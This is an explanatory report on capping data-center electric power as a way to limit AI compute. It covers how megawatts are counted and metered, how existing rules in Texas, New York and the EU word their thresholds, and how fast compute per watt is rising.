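# Data-center power capacity as a cap on AI compute

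## What a power cap on AI would limit

A power cap on artificial intelligence is an upper limit, in megawatts, on the electric power available to data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies make and run AI models. One government could write such a cap into law, or several could adopt one by treaty. It is one of several proposals to slow or halt the most dangerous AI work by limiting "compute", or computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the usual reasons for limiting compute, which are that the most advanced models need enormous amounts of it and that the machines supplying it are large physical objects, easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Most such proposals count chips or calculations, but a power cap would measure the electric power that all chips need to run.

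Builders and brokers already measure the size of data centers in megawatts rather than by floor area, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A single server might use a few hundred watts. A large data center can need 100 megawatts (MW), or 100 million watts, roughly the demand of 75,000 homes.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a data center from the public grid, from on-site generators, or from both. Grid power arrives at high voltage, and large transformers step it down for use inside the campus. Engineers call on-site power "behind-the-meter" because it never passes through the public grid's meter. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, uses both sources, starting on its own gas turbines and adding a grid connection as it grows, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks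 the inputs to AI development, and much of the public data on this subject comes from it. Diesel generators usually stand by for outages. The plans for one site Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them.

From the transformers, current runs through switches and batteries to the racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the computers. A standard AI rack from the chip designer Nvidia contains 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI accelerator, a chip specialized for AI calculations. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws a tenth of that.

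Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a modern AI data center, liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a stream of water. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, then move the heat outdoors, and some sites add towers that cool by evaporation. This equipment also uses electricity.

Epoch AI has used the specifications of recent Nvidia systems to estimate how a data center's power is divided. Servers draw 1.53 watts for every watt that goes to their GPUs, because they also contain ordinary processors and networking parts. Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, which gives the IT power, the part that reaches computing, storage and network equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by about 1.4, a factor called the power usage effectiveness (PUE). The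 data center as a whole therefore draws about 2.44 watts for each watt that goes to the GPUs. At a full load of 100 MW, the GPUs get about 41 MW, the rest of the servers 22, other IT equipment 9, and cooling, lighting and losses the remaining 28 or so. The split varies with the building. Epoch AI assumes a PUE nearer 1.2 for large operators such as Google and Amazon, which gives the GPUs about 48%.

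From here it is easy to see why more chips need more power. Each accelerator has a rated maximum draw, and a second identical one doubles it and brings its own share of server, switch and chiller load. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 10 MW, so 100,000 would need something like 100 MW. Stated generally:

computing speed ≤ facility power × share reaching the accelerators × energy efficiency

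Computing speed is measured here in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) done per second, and energy efficiency is the FLOP/s that an accelerator delivers per watt. A power cap fixes the first term on the right side of the equation. It does not limit the other two, and chip designers raise the last one, energy efficiency, with every generation.

The chips use power for two kinds of work, training and inference, and one site can do both at once. Training makes or improves a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. A recent training run for a leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), and companies spread it over hundreds of thousands of GPUs to finish in a reasonable time. Inference runs a finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer. One answer takes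 only about 100 trillion operations, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A million of those make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Data-center statistics usually give energy per year, but a cap would be in megawatts, so the figures need converting. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the world's data-center consumption at 485 TWh in 2025. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts). This covers every kind of data center, including those that serve websites and store files. The IEA's projection for 2030, 950 TWh, is an average of about 108 GW.

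A limit on energy would work differently from a limit on power. A site that drew 100 MW continuously would use 876,000 MWh in a year. If a law capped only annual energy use, at that amount, a developer could build a 1,000 MW site, use the whole allowance on one 36-day training run, and leave the machines off until the next year. A 100 MW power cap would prevent this by limiting how fast the site can compute at any moment, but it wouldn't limit how long the developer could run the site.

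### How large AI data centers are now

The best-documented estimate of the world total is about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips of each type that the main manufacturers had sold by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything around the chips. The estimate extrapolates some sales for the last quarter and leaves out smaller chipmakers. It also assumes that every chip runs at full power, so dividing it by the 55 GW above would not give AI's share, because that figure is the average power data centers drew over a year. The total will have grown since then. Ostrovsky reports that data-center power requirements have been roughly doubling every year.

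The largest single site that Epoch AI tracks is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company has about 1,246 MW of IT power there, and the site's chips have the computing capacity of some 1.5 million H100s. Colossus 2 took the lead only recently. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, put Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong, though the scale is not in doubt. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

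A typical new campus is much smaller. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power in total, or 20.4 GW with cooling and losses. That averages about 160 MW of IT power per site, or about 120 MW without the five largest. Even the lower figure overstates the size of a typical campus, because Epoch AI mostly looks for sites that will exceed 100 MW when complete.

Announced plans are a poor guide to how much power data centers will use. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers proposals for sites above 100 MW. The institute, which advises data-center operators, expects developers to build half of these sites and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so it concludes that only a quarter of the planned power will be used. That estimate seems a little low, since it appears to leave out the power used by sites that open but fall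 short of their planned capacity. Even so, a cap that counted announced plans would mostly count power that never exists.

### Three forms of cap

A per-site cap would forbid any data center above a set power, such as 100 MW. It would limit how much compute an operator can concentrate in one place but not total compute, since a company could build as many 100 MW sites as it can afford. The cap would also have to define where a site ends. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart. A drafter would also have to consider fiber-optic links between distant sites, since Epoch AI's researchers have sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

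A cap on a country's total would limit the combined power capacity of its data centers and leave the government to divide the allowance. One enormous site would be legal as long as the total stayed under the cap. The difficulty is that countries start from very different positions. In its overview of AI data centers, Epoch AI expected American ones to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. By its comparison, 30 GW is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. A uniform cap of 30 GW per country would constrain the United States fairly soon, but wouldn't limit Britain any more than the British grid already does.

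The third form limits how many new megawatts a country may connect each year. It doesn't restrict existing sites, which probably makes it the easiest of the three to negotiate, and it turns exponential growth into linear growth. Starting from 30 GW, total capacity would reach 240 GW after three years if it doubled every year, but 45 GW with an allowance of 5 GW a year. A moratorium, meaning a temporary halt on approving, connecting or building new data centers, sets the allowance to zero.

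One American bill of this last type already uses a megawatt threshold. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Senator Sanders's office, would halt construction of new AI data centers, and one of its two tests for identifying them starts with a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW. The threshold helps determine which buildings the ban covers, but it doesn't limit how much power anyone may use.

### The units in existing proposals

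The plans for international agreements on AI have so far put their limits in other units. An early treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had as its main provision a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight later proposals. Four of the eight deal with verification and leave the limits open. The other four are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main limits are these:

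| Proposal | Total compute for one training run | Computing speed or chips in one place |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | ban above 10²⁵ FLOP | none |
| Scher and colleagues | ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, license above 10²⁵ | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, license above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, license above 10²⁵ | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, license above 10¹⁸ |

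None of them uses megawatts. The limit on FLOP/s is the most similar to a power cap, because both restrict a rate. The table shows how limiting a rate can reinforce a limit on total training compute. Under Miotti and colleagues' numbers, the largest legal cluster would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the banned amount of training. Under Aguirre's, it would need about 116 days.

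Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would be hard to enforce with a power cap. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 16 H100s draw about 16 kW, the load of 16 American homes, and no practical electricity rule could pick that out. Limits that tight require counting chips. A power cap suits rules aimed at thousands of chips at a time.

The plans that involve electricity mostly use it for detection. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include monitoring power consumption to find data centers that a country has not declared. Scher and colleagues list such monitoring with supply-chain records, whistleblowers and inspections as ways to locate chips. The one other use is shutting chips down. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once every chip is in a monitored facility, an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. They treat such a shutdown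 as the last resort when other checks fail.

The preference for FLOP is reasonable, since total training compute is much closer than electricity to what these proposals are meant to restrict. But a FLOP count is hard to check from a distance. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. If a power limit worked, inspectors could check it with only a meter at the site boundary. Whether it would work depends on several separate claims.

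### The six premises

The case for a power cap rests on these:

1. The parties can define a data center's power in a way they all accept, and can count it.
2. The power available to a data center sets an upper bound on the compute it can deliver.
3. The watts that the parties count are watts that go to AI.
4. A limit on those watts also limits the dangerous uses of AI.
5. Large power loads are hard to hide from the other parties.
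6. New power capacity takes so long to build that the others have time to notice and respond.

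## Which megawatts to count: nameplate, contracted, IT and metered power

The first premise requires a definition of a data center's power that every party accepts. Engineers, utilities and regulators count a site's megawatts in at least four ways, and one count can be several times another. A cap of "100 megawatts" with no further definition would let each party choose the count that suited it.

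### The four quantities

Nameplate capacity is the maximum rated power of the installed equipment. The manufacturer puts the rating on a plate fixed to each machine, so an inspector with access to the machine doesn't have to rely on the operator's records. It is harder to decide which machines to add up. Transformers, turbines, diesel generators and servers all have ratings, and adding them all together would count the same power more than once as it passes from one machine to the next. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and anyone can read the number and size of the generators from it, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak draw, but sometimes it is much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. An estimate from generators can therefore be too low as well as too high.

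Contracted capacity is the maximum power that a grid operator or supplier has agreed to deliver to a site. The utility and its customer both know the figure, and a regulator can demand to see the contract. The figure excludes power the site generates itself. It is also only a weak guide to actual use, since many customers never come near the power they have reserved.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines IT power in two ways and requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. "Installed information technology power demand" is the sum of the nominal power demand of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. "Rated information technology load" is the largest IT load that the building's power distribution and cooling can handle while still providing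 the service the operator wants. Operators report the installed figure, or the rated figure if they can't determine the installed one, and state which they used. If the figure changed during the year, they report a weighted average, so a site that grew from 50 MW to 150 MW halfway through would report 100 MW. Checking either figure requires access to the site, and even the operator may have to ask its customers, because in a colocation data center the customers own the computers and the operator only rents them space, power and cooling.

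Metered power is the power a site draws, recorded as an average over each short interval, often 15 minutes. Utilities keep these records for billing, and inspectors can test a meter against a calibrated one. However, the readings miss any power that doesn't pass through a meter. They also show only past use, so a site that drew 60 MW all year may be able to draw 200 MW the next day.

PUE and load factor connect these quantities. Operators normally calculate PUE, the multiplier for cooling and losses, by dividing a facility's total energy use over a year by the energy its IT equipment used. Epoch AI also uses a peak PUE, which divides the facility's total power capacity by its IT capacity, and expects it to be slightly higher than the yearly average because hot days need more cooling. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry's yearly average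 at 1.52, with new large sites routinely reporting 1.3 or lower. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Load factor is the average power drawn divided by the maximum available. Utilities often divide by the site's own highest draw instead, which gives a larger number, so load factors are comparable only when they use the same denominator.

### A worked example

An imaginary campus is in its second year of operation. Its grid contract allows 100 MW in the first year, 150 MW in the second and 200 MW from the third. The substation has three 100 MW transformers, although two could carry the full 200 MW. The site also has four 25 MW gas turbines, of which the operator never runs more than three at once, and eighty 2.5 MW diesel generators for outages.

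The ratings of all the IT equipment in the building total 150 MW, but the building can power and cool only 130 MW of it. The PUE is 1.3 at peak and averages 1.2 over the year. The whole campus drew a maximum of 140 MW during the year and an average of 98 MW. The turbines supplied a steady 50 MW and the grid supplied the rest.

| What the parties count | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity of all supply equipment (300 + 100 + 200) | 600 |
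| Contracted capacity, final step | 200 |
| Contracted capacity, this year | 150 |
| IT power, sum of equipment ratings | 150 |
| Metered power, highest of the year, all sources | 140 |
| IT power, most the building can support | 130 |
| Metered power, yearly average, all sources | 98 |
| Metered IT power, yearly average (98 ÷ 1.2) | 82 |
| Metered power, yearly average, grid only | 48 |

A rival government could add up the equipment and accuse the operator of exceeding a 100 MW cap six times over, and the operator could truthfully reply that the campus averages 98 MW. The load factor also depends on which capacity figure is used. It is 44% of the 225 MW available this year from the grid contract and three turbines, but 70% of the campus's own peak.

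How much computing the campus could support depends on whichever limit it reaches first:

usable IT power = the smallest of (IT equipment ratings, rated IT load of the building, supply ÷ peak PUE)

Usable IT power is the smallest of the three values, 150 MW, 130 MW and 225 ÷ 1.3 = 173 MW, so it is 130 MW. The building's cooling and wiring set this limit. If the operator improved them, usable IT power would rise to 150 MW without any new supply.

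Outsiders rarely have such clear figures. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Epoch AI collected six estimates of each building's facility power, some based on reported capacity and others on cooling equipment or chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Why the numbers diverge

Much of the imaginary campus's 600 MW is redundancy. The European regulation requires operators to report redundancy in a standard notation, in which N is the equipment needed under normal conditions, N+1 adds one spare and 2N duplicates the whole set. The campus's transformers and turbines are N+1. A site with 2N transformers has twice the nameplate capacity it needs, but the extra capacity is unusable while the operator keeps it in reserve. Inspectors could use the same notation to subtract spares if they could check that the spares stay in reserve.

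Contracts often rise in yearly steps because utilities take years to add lines and transformers, and developers open their halls in stages. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, explains in its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) why applicants may be unable to switch on their full load on the date they requested. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) reports an average delay of 180 days for projects that entered service from 2022 through 2024. A cap therefore has to specify a year. The imaginary campus would meet a 150 MW limit on contracted capacity today, but its signed contract would put it over that limit next year.

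Operators may install more servers than they could run at full power, because a server's rating is its maximum draw and thousands of ordinary servers rarely reach it at the same time. An operator can put 150 MW of rated equipment under a 130 MW limit and rely on software to reduce power use if too many machines are busy at once. This probably works less well for AI training, where all the chips work on one job and tend to peak together.

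Data centers use much less power than they reserve, at least in Texas. ERCOT found that sites that entered service from 2022 through 2024 reached a highest draw averaging 49.8% of the power they had requested. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a newer analysis by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues for ERCOT and the consultancy DNV, used meter readings from 54 data centers. It found that the highest draw leveled off at between 40% and 50% of the authorized connection after about two years. Daily peaks averaged about 20% of the authorized connection in the first 1,000 days and 30% after five and a half years.

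These figures probably understate how much of its power capacity an AI campus uses. Only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centers; 28 belonged to cloud companies, 13 mined cryptocurrency and seven were colocation sites. The long-run percentages come from sites with at least four and a half years of operation, so those sites opened by early 2021. Owners of AI chips also have a strong reason to keep them running, because the equipment is expensive. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks.

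Still, under a freeze on contracted capacity, power use could keep growing until customers had filled their contracts. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9,042 MW of large loads, including data centers, with approval to switch on. In one month, the individual sites' peak draws added up to 3,883 MW. If Texas stopped approving new loads, those customers could in principle more than double their draw, though some would first have to finish building. A cap would also encourage customers to fill their contracts by making unused capacity scarce.

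The same update gives the highest combined draw at any one moment as 3,801 MW, only 2% below the sum of the individual peaks. If a country's sites behave like these, a cap on its total could use either method without much dispute.

Requests for new connections are a much worse guide. In June, ERCOT (2026) was tracking about 474 GW of large loads seeking connection, about 90% of them data centers. The whole Texas system peaks at about 85 GW, judging by Rosenberg and colleagues' figures. When utilities' data led to a preliminary forecast of about 368 GW of peak demand in 2032, ERCOT asked regulators to let it adjust the number. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes two methods. One would scale the forecast by the share of earlier projects that had switched on. ERCOT preferred the other, which screens projects more strictly.

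Part of the excess comes from developers who file several requests but intend to build only one project. Under Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6, regulators have proposed making developers disclose parallel requests, according to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The proposal would also discourage oversized contracts by returning customers' full security deposits only after they had operated at the contracted peak for five years, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. If that rule worked, contracted capacity would become a better measure of real use.

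### Hard cases

Suppose a site is allowed to draw 100 MW from the grid and has a 200 MWh battery that can deliver 50 MW. For four hours, the computers and their cooling can use 150 MW. The site then has to recharge the battery within the same 100 MW limit, which leaves less power for computing until the battery is full. Average power use over a week can't exceed 100 MW, so the battery does little for a training run that lasts months. Meters at the site boundary count this correctly because they record the power that charges the battery but not the power it discharges. A nameplate count that treated the battery as a 50 MW power source would overstate the power the site can sustain.

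Backup generators are harder to count. Switchgear normally feeds a hall from either the grid or its generators, so the hypothetical campus's 200 MW of diesel generators add nothing to its supply. But an operator who ran some halls on diesel all year would free grid power for new halls. The 2024 European regulation already requires operators to meter backup energy separately. A draft amendment, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would extend this separate measurement to all non-renewable generation on the site and clarify that it includes generation during normal operation.

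A cap couldn't just forbid operators to run these generators, because they may be needed in a grid emergency. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6* (2025), a House committee's version of Senate Bill 6, would have let ERCOT have large customers ordered in an emergency to switch to their generators or cut their load. A limit on running hours, with an exception for emergencies, would allow for that. The committee's version also required customers to disclose backup generators, but only if these could serve at least half of the site's demand. A campus with backup for a third of its load would not have had to disclose it, and judging by Epoch AI's remark about the largest AI sites, some of them probably have backup of that size.

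A cap based on grid contracts misses power from behind-the-meter plants. These plants can also hide a campus's consumption from the grid's meter. If a 300 MW power station feeds a 200 MW campus next door and the two share a connection, the grid's meter shows only 100 MW flowing out. Limits on electricity sales have a similar gap. The data-center toolkit of the AI Now Institute, an American research organization that favors strict limits on the industry, cites Maine's rule that data centers may take at most 25% of a provider's in-state electricity sales. Power that a campus generates for itself would probably not count as a sale. The Texas committee's text defined behind-the-meter generation as a plant able to serve the customer's full load, which would exclude turbines that can supply only part of a campus's load.

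The European method comes closest to solving this because it meters every source of supply. However, if a site has its own combined heat and power plant, the operator measures the fuel going in, which contains far more energy than the electricity coming out. Calculating a power cap would require measuring the electricity instead.

Some customers earn money by reducing their load when the grid is short of power. ERCOT observed that these flexible loads fall to 50% in the hours of highest demand from June through September, and to 15% in the hours when demand is highest after subtracting wind and solar. Grid planners care most about these hours, so their usual figure makes a flexible site look far smaller than it is. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that Texas data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, had 10.2 GW of installed capacity in 2025 but drew only 2.8 GW on summer weekday afternoons.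 A lower reading also doesn't prove that the computers have slowed down. Under the committee's text, a flexible customer could meet its obligation by running entirely on backup generators, and its grid meter would then read zero while the computers kept working.

### Wordings in existing rules

New York's governor signed an order on July 14, 2026 that pauses state environmental permits for large new data centers. The order applies to those that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, as quoted in Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*. Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, paraphrases this as "capable of drawing" 50 MW. The legislature had earlier passed a bill with a lower threshold, a peak demand of 20 MW, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order and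 the bill, like the other documents in this table, use megawatts to define who is covered.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What counts toward it |
|---|---|---|
| New York order | 50 MW | power the site consumes "or can consume" |
| New York bill | 20 MW | peak demand |
| AI Now toolkit | 20 MW | power the project uses, plans to use or is able to use |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | above 75 MW | total load at a single site, on a request for connection |
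| EU reporting regulation | 500 kW | ratings of installed IT equipment |

The phrase "can consume" covers unused capacity, which "peak demand" may not, but it leaves open what determines how much a site can consume. If a developer has a 49 MW grid contract and a building wired for 80 MW, the developer could argue that the contract sets the limit, and an official could argue that the wiring does. AI Now's wording goes further than New York's by including planned use, and its toolkit states that projects running on behind-the-meter power should also count.

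Texas bases its threshold on the power a customer requests. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* describes the covered customers as those asking for more than 75 MW at one site. That suits a law about grid costs and reliability, but as a limit on AI it would be easy to avoid, since a developer could request 74 MW and generate the rest on site. The proposed Texas rule also leaves a gap for expansions. It covers new connections of 75 MW or more, sites that reach 75 MW for the first time, and additions of at least 75 MW to sites already that large. On that wording, an 80 MW site could add 74 MW without triggering the rule. A cap on AI would have to count a site's total megawatts after each expansion.

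The European regulation is the most precise of the five about measurement but the least suited to very large sites. Its top size class starts at 10 MW, and it treats a campus as a group of data centers, each reported separately by its operator. A 300 MW campus shared equally by three operators could therefore appear in the database as three 100 MW sites.

### What a meter can show

At a declared site, inspectors would need meters in two places, both described in the European regulation. The outer meters sit on every incoming supply, including backup generators, ahead of the switchgear that selects between supplies. Their readings give peak and average facility power and the hours in which generators ran. The inner meters sit at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that feed the computers, and measure IT power.

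Comparing the two sets of meters can reveal cheating. Suppose the operator of the imaginary campus declared only the grid supply. The outer meters would average 48 MW and the inner ones 82 MW, a PUE of 0.59, which is impossible because a facility can't use less power than the computers inside it. If the operator concealed only 10 MW, the apparent PUE would be about 1.08, slightly better than Google's average and hard to believe at a campus designed for 1.2. That would justify a closer inspection but wouldn't prove cheating.

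A meter's time resolution matters as much as its position. European operators report annual energy use, which is enough to calculate the campus's 98 MW average but not its 140 MW peak. Interval readings would show both. No meter can show how much more power a site could draw, which determines how fast a party could exceed a limit.

Access to the readings may be a bigger obstacle than metering. ERCOT provided interval data from 54 data centers, but Randolph reports that figures for individual facilities are often inconsistent or unavailable to the public. Fengqi You, an energy systems professor at Cornell University whom she interviewed, considers data and transparency the hardest part of regulating the industry. The European Commission and member governments must keep each site's figures confidential and publish only national and EU totals. Parties to an agreement would need an exception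 to this rule so that their inspectors could see data from one another's sites. The Commission's 2026 draft would have operators record any scheme under which a certified third party validates their monitoring. This would be useful, but it would not replace inspections by the other parties.

### A ceiling, a tripwire and a yearly report

A ceiling should limit what a site could do, so it has to count all available power, whether or not the operator uses it. Under national law, the best definition is the highest step of the grid contract plus all on-site generation that can run alongside the grid. For the imaginary campus, that is 200 MW plus 100 MW of turbines, including the spare. An operator who wanted the spare excluded could let inspectors lock it out. A treaty needs a measure that is harder to change, such as transformer ratings, because a government that controls its utilities can rewrite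 contracts quickly. Counting transformer ratings would put the campus at 400 MW, or 300 MW with one transformer locked out. Any metered reading above the ceiling would then prove a violation.

Facility power seems a better basis for a ceiling than IT power, although IT power is closer to compute. With 100 MW of facility power, a site at the industry's average PUE of 1.52 gets 66 MW to its IT equipment, and one at Google's 1.09 gets 92 MW. A facility cap would thus let operators gain compute by improving their cooling. But PUE can't fall below 1, so a site now at 1.3 could increase its IT power by at most 30%. An IT cap would close this gap, but it would require sealed meters throughout the building and lead to arguments over what counts as IT. Fans inside a server usually count but pumps outside it don't, so a change of cooling design would shift megawatts into or out of the capped total.

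A tripwire is a threshold that triggers notification or inspection. The AI Now toolkit's broad wording works well here because overcounting does little harm when the only consequence is a visit. The count should leave out only bare connection requests, since inspectors who followed up on all 474 GW in the Texas queue would spend most of their time on projects that nobody will build. ERCOT's 2025 forecast separates projects with a signed agreement and a financial commitment from those that a utility officer vouches for, and only 55.4% of the vouched-for projects due in 2024 had switched on. A tripwire could take effect when the developer signs and pays, or when the first on-site generator arrives if there is no grid contract.

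Metered power is the natural basis for a yearly report. The European form already covers energy by source, IT energy and installed IT power, and operators must keep records of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. For a power cap, they would also need to report the site's highest draw of the year and its contracted capacity for each coming year. Reporting contracted capacity would let the other parties see next year's megawatts before the operator could use them.

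## How much compute a megawatt buys

The second premise of the case for a power cap is that power sets an upper bound on compute. This is true at any given moment, but the bound depends on the chips in the building and rises as companies install better ones. Most estimates put the rise at 30% to 40% a year, so the compute allowed under a fixed cap would double roughly every two years.

### The conversion formula

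A site's peak computing speed follows from the formula given earlier, with the PUE now as a separate factor:

peak computing speed = facility power ÷ PUE × accelerator share × energy efficiency

IT power is facility power divided by the PUE, and the accelerator share is the fraction of it that reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia systems implies an accelerator share of about 57%. Energy efficiency here is based on the chip manufacturer's stated maximum speed.

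At a site with 100 MW of facility power, a PUE of 1.4 and Nvidia H100 chips, the accelerators get 41 MW, enough for about 58,000 H100s at 700 watts each. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, so the site's peak speed is about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, implies that 100,000 H100s need 100 MW, which looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis had 139 MW of IT power, excluding cooling, in September 2024, when it held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. A drafter who relied on the rule of thumb would set the power cap too low for the compute it was meant to allow.

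Improvements in PUE and the accelerator share can raise compute per megawatt only so far. Accelerators draw 41% of facility power, so eliminating all cooling losses and all other equipment would give a one-time gain of 2.4 times, and real gains are much smaller. The accelerators' energy efficiency has no such arithmetic limit, and over several years it accounts for nearly all the growth in compute per megawatt.

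The formula gives a theoretical maximum. In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a run achieves 40% of peak speed. Power capacity still caps compute, since waiting only lowers the amount a site delivers, but a developer can get more compute from the same capacity by writing software that keeps the chips busier.

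### How fast efficiency is rising

In October 2024, Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI accelerators had been improving by about 40% a year, which doubles it roughly every two years. Epoch AI still gives roughly 40% in its overview of AI energy use, which has entries up to September 2026.

Pilz and colleagues measured the efficiency of whole installations by dividing each AI supercomputer's peak speed by the peak power of its data center, cooling included. From a dataset of about 500 systems, they used the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). It jumped with each new generation of Nvidia chips, while better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year.

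The two results differ less than they seem to. The 40% figure lies inside the confidence interval, and it describes only chips, whereas a whole installation also contains servers, switches and cooling, which improve at different rates. Pilz and colleagues couldn't observe all of those improvements, because they assumed that chips use a fixed fraction of IT power when they had no reported power figure.

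The number format can matter more. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers is less precise but takes less energy. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. Pilz and colleagues note that developers moved training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit, during the study period. A developer who moves a whole run from 16 to 8 bits gets about twice the operations from the same chips and power. Both of these trends use 16-bit speeds throughout, so they exclude that gain.

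Epoch AI's records for the largest data centers give another estimate, this one in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power doubled every ten months over nearly the same period, or 2.3 times a year. Compute therefore went through about 1.7 doublings a year and power through 1.2. The difference, half a doubling, is the growth in compute per watt:

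3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

The evidence behind this ratio is thin, with only six records for the power trend and ten for the compute trend. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, compute growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year and power growth from 1.5 to 2.9. The site with the most power is not always the one with the most compute. Epoch AI also estimates most sites' compute by multiplying their power by the efficiency of the chips their owners probably use, so the ratio partly reflects its assumptions about chips.

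SpaceXAI has disclosed the chips at both its Memphis sites, which allows a cleaner comparison. In September 2024, Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the newer site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW in June 2026, or 1,175 per megawatt. Compute per megawatt therefore grew by a factor of 1.32 per year between the two sites.

Projections show compute per megawatt growing faster. DataCenterNews reports that the chip designer AMD has a scenario for 2030 in which the same energy yields 20 times as much compute as in 2024, or growth of 1.65 times a year. AMD has a commercial interest in this scenario, which depends on products it hasn't built. But the sites that Epoch AI expects to open by 2028 imply similar growth, of 1.5 to 1.6 times a year.

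| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in compute per watt, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 | two sites, 8-bit, 2024 to 2026 | 1.32 |
| Pilz and colleagues | whole installations, 16-bit, 2019 to 2025 | 1.34 |
| Epoch AI, chips | leading chips, 16-bit, to 2024 | 1.40 |
| Epoch AI, site records | largest sites, 8-bit, 2024 to 2026 | 1.4 |
| Google's Omaha site | projection, 8-bit, 2026 to 2028 | 1.6 |
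| AMD's scenario | projection, 2024 to 2030 | 1.65 |

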